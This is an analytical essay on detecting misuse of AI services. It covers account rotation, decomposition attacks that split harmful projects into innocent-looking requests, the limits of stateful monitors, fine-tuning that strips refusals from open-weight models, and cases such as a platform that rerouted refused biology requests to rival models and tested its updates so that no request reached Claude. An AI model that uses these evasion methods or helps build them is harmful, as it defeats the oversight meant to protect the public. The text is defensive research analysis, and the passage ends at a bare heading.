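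Payment methods and timing can also help identify an actor. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, as if a system were distributing the work among them. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An actor can hide some of these signs. The accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections, which would have left investigators fewer shared cards or servers to find.

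The purpose of the requests is harder to disguise. In one prompt typical of the distillation campaigns, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any student might make the same request. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

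Sometimes the best evidence of who is behind an account is information that users carelessly leave attached to their requests. Anthropic used such information to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and in Moonshot's case it matched the public profiles of senior staff. This information can distinguish two customers of the same proxy network, whereas evidence that their accounts share a server cannot. But developers can't rely on it against people who take care to remove it.

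### The cost of wrong links

Linking accounts is prone to error because there are so many pairs to compare. A service with a million accounts has

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

pairs. If a method wrongly links only one unrelated pair in every billion, it still produces 500 wrong links. With ten million accounts, there are 100 times as many pairs and about 50,000 wrong links.

Whether 500 wrong links are tolerable depends on how many correct ones the method finds, so a method can work very well for exposing large networks but be useless for small ones. An actor with 100 accounts creates 4,950 genuine pairs. If the method finds all of them and there are no other malicious actors, about 91% of its links are right. An actor with five accounts creates only ten genuine pairs, so about 2% of the links are right even if the method finds all ten.

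An error rate of one in a billion is also hard to reach. Suppose a shared network links one unrelated pair of accounts in 100,000, and matching working hours link one in 10,000. Requiring both signs would give an error rate of one in a billion only if the signs were independent, but colleagues in the same office share both. False links will therefore tend to occur within groups like these, and a careless investigator could mistake an ordinary company for a criminal network.

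Wrong links can also chain unrelated accounts together. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a server with C, a simple grouping method puts all three in one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. Proxy networks make this worse because they deliberately put unrelated users on the same servers. An investigator who grouped accounts by server alone could have merged Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi into one actor.

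A developer can avoid most wrong links by starting from a confirmed case. Comparing one malicious account with the other 999,999 involves only about a million pairs, so at one wrong link per billion pairs, the expected number of errors is 0.001. Even with an error rate a thousand times higher, the developer would expect only one wrong link, which an investigator can check by hand. But somebody has to catch the first account, so this method can't find actors whose accounts never raise an alarm.

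### Does rotation give itself away?

Rotating through thousands of accounts tends to make an actor easier to find, because opening and running that many is conspicuous. Suppose a method recognises only 1% of the pairs of accounts run by the same actor. Alibaba's 5,000 accounts form about 12.5 million pairs, so the method would still find around 125,000 links, or about 50 for each account. Almost any consistent habit would expose a network of that size. For an actor with five accounts, the same method would find 0.1 links on average, so it would usually find none.

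OpenAI did catch an actor who used each account for only one conversation. In the case it named "ScopeCreep", a Russian-speaking actor developed Windows malware and hid it in a fake version of a popular gaming aid. The actor signed up with temporary email addresses, used each conversation to make one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI's automated detection of cyber abuse still found the activity, apparently at an early stage. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the company hosting the fake program to take it down.

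This is encouraging, but some of the conversations were suspicious by themselves. The actor asked for help with hiding a program from antivirus scans and fixing the code that sent an alert whenever the program infected a new victim. Rotation hid how the requests fitted together, but a monitor could recognise requests like these without information from the other accounts. If every request had looked like ordinary programming, a monitor would have had to link the accounts to detect the misuse. Another actor may have used the same approach more carefully and escaped detection.

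Detection also depends on how many requests an actor needs. A company that wants to copy a model needs millions of answers, and a scammer may need thousands of messages a day. But someone who wants help with a few difficult steps of an attack may need only 50 or 100 answers, which five accounts could collect in a month without unusual activity on any of them. They could also buy access from a reseller who handles the rotation. The developer might well discover the reseller's network because it is large, but this customer's hundred requests would be mixed in with millions of others. So finding no small rotated operations is weak evidence that there are none, even for a developer that regularly finds enormous ones.

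### From banning accounts to banning actors

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation and act against everything that organisation uses, instead of dealing with proxy accounts one at a time. Suppose a developer catches one of an actor's 20 accounts and has an independent 90% chance of finding each of the other 19. The chance of finding them all is 0.9^19, or about 14%, so the actor will probably keep at least one account, and can open more. If the developer knows who the actor is, it can recognise those new accounts and connect them to work it has already seen.

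Identifying actors also makes mistakes more harmful, because a wrong decision about an organisation can cut off everyone who works there instead of one customer. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence to ban an organisation, and its investigators may need to leave some accounts active while they collect it, which gives the actor more time.

A quick ban can destroy information in another way. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used over 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. Most of the studio's Claude accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its general measures against account abuse often shut down such accounts. If these measures had shut down all of the studio's accounts before anybody investigated, Anthropic would have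 recorded a few more cases of proxy use and no dating scam. Developers could reduce this loss by taking a sample of the accounts they ban for fraud and investigating what the people behind them were doing.

Actors also learn from being banned. In 2024, OpenAI shut down an operation, probably linked to Iran, that wrote content for X, Instagram and a set of websites. When the operators came back, they seemed to try harder to keep their lines of work separate, and the comments OpenAI found appeared only on X. The operation may have shrunk, or OpenAI may have found only one part of it and the operators may have made the rest harder to link.

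When the links between accounts are uncertain, a developer can count actors twice, once with a strict rule for linking accounts and once with a loose one. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts. Grouping only those that share both a payment card and a distinctive pattern of requests gives 400 groups, while grouping those that share either one gives 150. Neither is the true number of actors, but if both counts rise by half over the following year, a change in how the developer links accounts is less likely to explain the rise than if only one had risen. The developer would have to treat resold and stolen accounts separately, splitting one account's activity among the several people who used it. Anthropic's reports suggest that this is possible only when those people reveal something about themselves in their requests.

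## Decomposition: harmful projects made of ordinary requests

A developer can link all of an actor's accounts and still not know what the actor is doing, because each request may look like ordinary work. Decomposition works because many harmful projects consist of steps that legitimate users also need.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Its author needs code to find documents on a computer, code to encrypt them and code to send a short message to a server. Programmers ask for all three every day, because backup software does the same things. A classifier that reads one request at a time can either block requests for encryption code, which also blocks people writing backup software, or allow them, which gives the criminal one of the three pieces. Making the classifier more accurate doesn't help, because the criminal and the programmer may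 send exactly the same words.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Before a bomb attack outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, without asking in any of these questions how to build a bomb.

Researchers worked out the idea for language models in 2024. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al.) formally describes how forbidden information can leak through a series of permissible answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt) shows that an adversary can divide a task between two models, neither of which would have completed it alone. A weak model with no safeguards splits up the task and assembles the result, while a strong model that would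 refuse the whole task answers the innocent-looking parts.

The natural defence is a stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones. Whether it works depends mostly on which earlier requests it can connect to the current one.

### How much an actor gains by splitting a task

Older safety tests could not measure the gain from decomposition. Some of their tasks were so easy that a weak model could do them unaided, and others were so mild that strong models answered them. Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing dataset on biological and cyber hazards to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if Claude refused it, several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving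 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity, all multiple choice.

The simulated attacker was a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which did little better than guess when it worked alone. It could call a stronger model up to twelve times per question. The researchers compared decomposition with several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a question it would normally refuse. The share of biology questions answered correctly was:

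| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition helped most against the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the fragments. Splitting up questions that a strong model would answer anyway made the results worse, so the gain came from getting around refusals rather than from working in smaller steps.

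The gain on cyber questions was modest, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place. The estimate is also rough, because there were only 15 questions and each one moves the score by almost seven percentage points.

The gain also depends on how weak the attacker's own model is. When Brown and colleagues replaced the small model with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, it answered 73% of the biology questions correctly both alone and with GPT-5's help. Another large model, Llama-3.1-405B, rose from 34% to 71% with help, though it started low partly because it refused some questions. As open-weight models improve, attackers may have less reason to take parts of a project to a commercial service. These percentages measure access to knowledge better than they measure danger, because making a weapon takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions about it.

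### When the monitor can see the whole project

Brown and colleagues also measured detection using AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard, a classifier that judges prompts one at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on fragments of harmful questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

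Next they gave the detector a memory for each user. A memory of the latest prompts is easy to defeat because an attacker can fill it with harmless ones, so they kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model, Llama-3-70B, judge them together. The detector's AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. In a test where 1% of a malicious user's prompts were harmful, a single-prompt detector set to catch 90% of the harmful prompts was right in 1.5% of its alarms. The detector with a memory, set to catch 90% of malicious users, was right in 13%, so most of its alarms were still false.

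Monitors can catch more misuse when they read an entire conversation, including what the model did. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The transcripts cover decomposition and prompt injection, in which somebody hides a malicious instruction in material that the agent reads. For decomposition, they used 582 harmful projects from a dataset by Chen and colleagues (2025), each split into three to thirteen requests. When monitors were tuned to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful projects, while one that saw the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%.

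The benchmark also measures when the first alarm comes. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the window opens when the agent agrees to send a phishing email. The agent then collects the passwords that come back and logs in, and the window closes when it mails the stolen data to the attacker. The monitor with the 96% catch rate raised its first alarm inside the window in only 17% of harmful conversations, and even the best monitor did so in only about half. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no harm.

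An early warning can help stop an attack, but an investigator who opens the case that early may find nothing wrong and close it. The number of alarms is also a poor measure of harm done. For most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step.

One model wrote nearly all of the dialogue in these transcripts, and every project stayed within one conversation. A 10% false positive rate would also produce 100,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good scores on their benchmark give no evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary.

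There is evidence, though, that developers can reassemble split projects. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The campaign's operators divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine security maintenance, and Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic also found the weapons group in Yemen, which had spread its work over many sessions so that none showed the full aim.

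### Three requests in two worlds

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a monitor can do when the developer cannot tell which requests belong together.

Suppose the three ransomware requests come from three accounts with nothing in common. One criminal might control all three and combine the answers on a private computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who are each working on something legitimate and never meet. The developer's records would be the same in either case, including the wording of the requests, the times, the account details and the answers. The only difference is what happens to the answers afterwards, which the developer can't see.

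A monitor bases its decisions on the records, so it must treat the two worlds alike. If it blocks the criminal's second request, it also blocks the second stranger's. Making some decisions at random doesn't help, since the monitor would still block each request with the same probability in both worlds.

The result holds even for the ideal defender that Sun and colleagues imagine, who has unlimited computing power, the complete history of requests and exact knowledge of what each one provides. Further analysis of the same records would not help, because the records are identical in both worlds, so any suspicion score, summary or second look at the model's answers would be identical too. Only new information could distinguish the two worlds, such as reliable evidence that one person received all three answers.

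Statisticians say a quantity is not identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would not determine it. This is a worse problem than a small sample or a low detection rate. A developer could record a million such sets of three requests without learning whether criminals had completed a million projects or none. Blocking requests would not help it find out, because a refusal looks the same in the records whether or not the user was a criminal.

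### Legitimate users decide what protection costs

The monitor can still stop attacks if the developer is willing to refuse some legitimate users. It only has to block one piece of a project, because the project fails if any piece is missing. Suppose ten people ask for the encryption code, one of them is the criminal, and the monitor can't tell which. To be certain of stopping the criminal, it must refuse all ten. To have an even chance, it must refuse half of them, which on average means refusing 4.5 of the nine legitimate users.

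Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can improve on this trade when the attacker makes one attempt and the requests really are indistinguishable:

attack success = 1 − B / D

Here B is the average number of legitimate requests the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task, choosing the cheapest piece to block in each. Attack success means the success rate on whichever task the monitor protects least. In their dataset of 11,393 legitimate requests, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the total. A monitor that may block only 1% of them, about 114 requests, can therefore do no better than this:

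1 − 114 / 1,998 ≈ 94%

The monitor can stop attacks while refusing far fewer legitimate requests if it can recognise legitimate users. Suppose the nine legitimate requests all come from a software company that has used the same account for months, while the criminal opened an account this morning. The monitor can refuse encryption code to new accounts, which stops the criminal and barely affects the company. For the same set of requests in the dataset, stopping every attack meant refusing about 0.8% of the legitimate ones when they arrived through stable, recognisable groups, compared with 17.5% when each user was new.

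Real services probably lie in between. Sun and colleagues also simulated many mixed arrangements, with a rule against newcomers that could block at most 1% of legitimate requests. In the median arrangement, 80% of attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th.

Whether such a defence is usable therefore depends largely on a developer's customers. The developer can investigate part of this by measuring how many of the people who ask for a sensitive kind of code are new or ask only once. A company that sells to established businesses will probably find a smaller share of such users than one that runs a free chatbot. But an actor with a stolen key will look like an established customer, so a rule that trusts familiar accounts would let that actor through.

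### An experiment with 91 tasks

To test practical monitors, Sun and colleagues generated small programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them in an isolated environment. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it outright, an uncensored local model could not complete it alone, a protected service correctly answered each piece when the local model submitted it separately, and the assembled program passed its tests. Of 491 tasks, 262 qualified. The main dataset contains the 91 for which the researchers had at least ten legitimate requests matching each piece.

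These 91 tasks need 365 pieces of functionality. The 11,393 matched requests are for the same functionality in harmless settings. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations, served as unrelated background traffic. A policy counted as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the background traffic.

The researchers compared ten policies, of which one did nothing and eight were practical monitors. The tenth had a privilege that no real monitor has, an exact list of which request provides which piece. The results on the main evaluation tasks, with one attempt per piece, were:

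| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Four practical monitors | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Three other practical monitors | 94–95% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Privileged monitor, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |

Every policy either exceeded a cap or let nearly all attacks through. On new kinds of tasks, the practical monitors that stayed within both caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The monitor with the running summary reduced attack success to 2.5% on these tasks, but only by blocking 65% of the matched legitimate requests.

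The privileged monitor shows the dilemma most clearly. If it adds up requests across all accounts, it catches every attack but also reacts when unrelated people ask for the pieces of a harmful program. If it keeps a separate tally for each account, the attacker uses a new account for each piece and every attack succeeds. Sun and colleagues calculated that a monitor with a record of who received each answer would stop every attack without blocking any legitimate requests. Repeated attempts make the defender's position worse, because an attacker can learn from refusals what kind of request gets through.

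### How far the result applies

The experiment is not fully independent of the theory, because Sun and colleagues rotated the attacker's role among the matching requests, so no monitor could have picked out the attacker by wording. They justify this by arguing that a real attacker may choose any wording. They also checked whether the original attack requests read differently from the legitimate ones. Several monitors could tell them apart almost perfectly, but only because the legitimate requests all began with the same standard text. Once the researchers deleted that text, the monitors did about as well as guessing. However, models wrote both sets of requests, and there is no public data on how closely real criminals' fragments resemble real programmers' requests.

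The practical monitors were also weaker than they needed to be, since all four that relied on a language model's judgement used one with only two billion parameters. But a 35-billion-parameter model did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked it whether small sets of requests completed a harmful task, it could catch every harmful set only by wrongly flagging 48% of the harmless ones.

Another assumption is that the developer can't link the attacker's identities. That is too pessimistic for an operation with thousands of accounts but realistic for someone with only five.

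The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues is the best evidence that a monitor can sometimes find related requests without knowing who sent them. They first built an attack in which a weaker model directs GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts and describes each step as ordinary engineering. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises using a standard method alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor with a modest false positive rate caught only about a fifth of these attacks.

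Their defence is a monitor that scores each request for suspicion and groups it with requests of similar meaning from all accounts. When enough suspicion has accumulated in a group, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together. The idea is that the requests in one attack still show signs of their shared aim. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing about 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, each with an error rate of about 1.5%.

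Sun and colleagues adapted the same method for their experiment, and it blocked nothing. The two results are compatible because the test conditions differed. In the 2026 test by Brown and colleagues, the harmless traffic consisted of general coding and web tasks, so an unusual cluster of related requests stood out. Sun and colleagues surrounded each fragment with legitimate requests for the same function and set stricter limits on wrongful blocking. Real traffic contains both kinds of legitimate request, in proportions that probably vary widely between fields. It also contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and an error rate of 1.5% would mean refusing about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor "does not solve" distributed misuse.

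The choice of tasks matters too. Sun and colleagues kept only harmful projects that split into two to six independent pieces, and nearly half of those they screened did not qualify. An intrusion into a company's network is harder to divide, because each step depends on the results of the last one and the requests keep referring to the same target. The theorem holds for any project that can be split, but nobody has measured what share of serious misuse can be.

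Finally, a developer might accept more wrongful blocking. When the cap on wrongly blocking matched requests was 10% instead of 1%, the best practical monitor in the main evaluation reduced attack success to 68%. On new kinds of task, raising the cap from 0.25% to 10% gained only one percentage point. But these caps apply only to requests for the sensitive functions, which may be rare. If they make up 0.1% of legitimate traffic, refusing 17.5% of them affects fewer than two in every 10,000 legitimate requests. That could be acceptable if the danger is serious enough. Anthropic has made a similar choice in biology, where the safeguards on its Fable 5 model restrict a wide range of research questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. These restrictions block the scientists who most need the answers, unless the developer checks who they are and gives them separate access.

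### Real requests with no visible purpose

The Russian procurement case in Anthropic's September report looks much like what the theory describes. Someone who identified themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. The goods included German magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers suitable for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Anthropic believes the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers. The user also had Claude plan deliveries through companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the emails to suppliers disguised who would use the goods.

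A legitimate purchasing department sends the same kinds of request, and Anthropic notes that each of these seemed "individually mundane". But the actor also had Claude write briefings for their director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An investigator could use those briefings, which were in the same account, to understand the supplier searches. If the actor had written the briefings without Claude, the account would have shown little more than a buyer comparing prices and arranging deliveries.

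In the two toxin cases, even the full history leaves the purpose unclear. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules from many animals and then a system for designing improved versions. The researcher said the aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the catalogue also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis, and the system could design those as well as medicines. Anthropic learned from information the researcher shared with Claude that the work was part of a state-supported programme.

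The other researcher, whose stated purposes were also largely medical, redesigned several toxins on a computer and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. This request might be a sign of a weapons project, but scientists also conceal details to protect unpublished work. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm.

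The monitor that Sun and colleagues describe lacks information about who combines the answers. In the toxin cases, by contrast, Anthropic could see a great deal of one person's work, but the harm would depend on what somebody later did with the results. Linking more accounts or interpreting the requests better would not reveal that. Anthropic concludes that in such highly technical fields, a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

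### Misuse recorded as legitimate use

When a developer misses an attack, its record of misuse is one case short. If the attack was decomposed into ordinary requests, the developer may also record several of them as examples of apparently legitimate use, which can distort what it learns later.

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alarms. Fifty come from openly malicious requests, 50 from fragments of well-disguised projects, and 900 from legitimate users. Reviewers who read each request separately confirm the first 50 and clear the other 950. The developer concludes that 5% of the alarms were correct, when the true figure is 10%. If the developer then retrains the monitor on the reviewers' decisions, the 50 fragments will be labelled harmless, and the monitor will be trained to ignore requests it had correctly flagged. The next version will raise fewer alarms on such fragments, which the developer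 will probably mistake for an improvement.

The developer's tests may not reveal the mistake. If the developer measures the detection rate on confirmed cases, the test omits disguised projects because nobody confirmed them. A monitor that caught all 50 open attacks and none of the fragments would score 100%. Appeals have the same weakness, since a banned actor can truthfully show that each request was the kind a legitimate customer might make.

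Reviewers can reduce these errors by reading a user's history before they dismiss an alarm, and by recording doubtful requests as unresolved instead of harmless. If the pieces are spread across accounts that nobody can link, the labels will stay wrong until outside evidence, such as prompt logs recovered from criminals, reveals the project. The developer can then correct its records only if it still has the old requests.

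## Misuse on local models and other channels the developer cannot see

When users rotate accounts or divide up a project, their requests still appear in the developer's records. If investigators later learn what to look for, they can search those records and find misuse they failed to recognise the first time. The developer has no such records when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine or uses a rival company's service.

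Zero data retention gives the developer only partial visibility. The developer's model answers the requests, but the developer does not keep their content. Businesses ask for this to protect confidential material such as patient records. The model can still refuse, and automated checks can still run as each request arrives. But the developer has only one chance to notice misuse, because nobody can reread the exchange later or run a newer classifier on it.

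| Where the misuse happens | What the developer can check at the time | What it can search later |
|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary service | Requests and answers | Stored requests and answers |
| Its service with zero data retention | Requests and answers, mostly by automated means | At most account and billing details |
| A rival's service | Nothing | Nothing, unless the rival shares its records |
| A local copy of an open-weight model | Nothing | Nothing |

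### Why safeguards rarely survive a download

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Much shorter training afterwards teaches it to refuse harmful requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of the changes made by such training as a "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities.

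Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals in the same way that training added them. Someone who has the weights (the model's parameters) trains the model on examples of the behaviour they want, and each step adjusts the weights slightly towards it. This takes much less training than teaching the model a subject, because the model only has to stop refusing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers could consistently undo the existing protections within several hundred steps, and often fewer.

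Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a damaged model is of little use to a criminal even if it agrees to everything. They rated the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74.

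The original developer cannot see the altered model's answers or how people use them. It also has no accounts to ban and cannot recall the copies.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers, which leaves much more evidence. The customer has to upload the training examples, so the developer can inspect them, test the resulting model and monitor its use. But Hossain and colleagues note that customers can hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, and that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, though, investigators may still have the training files and know which customer uploaded them.

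### Attempts to build lasting safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by removing documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from its pretraining data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a classifier to choose which of these to remove from the last part of the data. The stricter version used only keywords and removed about 8% of pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

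The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one form of the biology test. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training, and for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection. Fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge a model already has, but must teach missing knowledge almost from the beginning.

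Still, 10,000 steps is not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The makers of the biology dataset used in the attacks reported spending over $200,000 on it and its companion datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

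The filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it into the prompt. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This may matter less than it seems, since a person who already has the right passage can read it.

Filtering seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general dispositions, such as a willingness to write abusive text. A developer could perhaps remove most of what a model knows about dangerous viruses, but could hardly remove its ability to write short political comments, which is all many influence operations need.

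*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method, which removes individual words and passages instead of whole documents. A filtered model may fail to refuse requests about a dangerous subject because it has never studied the subject and doesn't recognise it. In an experiment with medical questions, models with token-level filtering learned to refuse twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Models with document-level filtering had trouble learning which requests to refuse.

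*DETER* (November 2026) goes further and trains the model during pretraining not to learn the chosen subject. The experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and the largest model had about one billion parameters. The method can also damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. When the researchers applied it only to the medical words in each document, the model lost less of its knowledge of biology but became easier to tamper with. The researchers say their results do not establish that the method would work for hazardous capabilities or in larger models.

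Defences added after pretraining have done worse. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six of them on four models at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest speed, the defended versions ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one. But one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general abilities.

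Zloczower and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of events, because the defender has to prepare for an attack of limited length before releasing the model, and the attacker can then keep training for as long as it takes. They did not test pretraining filters, so their results do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues also stopped their attacks at a fixed point. A safeguard that did last would protect people, but the developer still would not know if a thousand people had tried and failed to turn a downloaded model into a weapons adviser.

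### An influence operation that went ahead elsewhere

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement.

The plan had six parts. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi and attack her position on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and complaining to politicians. They would stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct public resentment towards American tariffs and away from China. Finally, they would post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

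ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. If nothing more had happened, OpenAI's records would have contained a refused request from a user who then gave up, which looks like a success for the safeguard.

At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the operation. The report covered the first five parts of the plan and omitted Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also listed hashtags the operation had launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it in posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were new. Their posts accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about tariffs, as the plan had proposed. None of the material appeared to come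 from OpenAI's models.

The operation seems to have achieved little. Most of the posts on X and Pixiv had no engagement, the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. OpenAI cautions that it probably found only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The refusal probably does not explain the poor results, because the operators carried out most of the plan anyway.

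The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in other provinces. In one update, the user claimed that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. The reports also mentioned AI models running on the teams' own computers, especially Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

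OpenAI's written report concludes that the campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. It separately describes the teams' use of local models, which it could not confirm. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* goes further and, citing OpenAI, describes it as likely that one of these models replaced ChatGPT in the campaign. However, people may have done the planning themselves.

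OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user wanted help editing a status report, which contained the hashtag investigators needed to find the posts. A more careful user would have edited the report on a local model too. OpenAI would also have missed this evidence if it had banned the account in mid-October and the user had not returned under another name.

### A research platform that routed around refusals

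The covert platform for life scientists that Anthropic discovered in May 2026 combined several of these blind spots. Its users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed their requests through computers in the United States to hide the requests' origin, and used a service with zero data retention to hide their contents.

According to Anthropic, investigators found the platform through a chikungunya grant application that would normally have gone through the platform itself, which suggests that this request took a less protected route. The platform's builders also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel, so investigators could see some of their development work, though they could see much less of what the scientists were asking.

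The builders knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, helped take down the relay networks and warned the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the builders were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

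The builders then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing an update, they tested it with requests that Claude normally refuses, and the update failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the builders described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

A system like this can make a developer's record look better while the research continues unchanged. Suppose the scientists send 1,000 requests a month and Claude refuses 50 of them. The developer sees 50 refusals, any of which might start an investigation. If the platform sends those 50 requests to another company's model instead, the developer loses only 5% of its traffic from the platform but no longer sees any refusals that might start an investigation.

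The chikungunya research did continue. Claude later helped edit papers from the project. The papers emphasised the functions the virus had lost rather than those it had gained. Anthropic inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. As in the Takaichi case, the developer learned about work done elsewhere because somebody brought the results back for editing. Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for offering its models safely in this field.

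### Why detected misuse can fall

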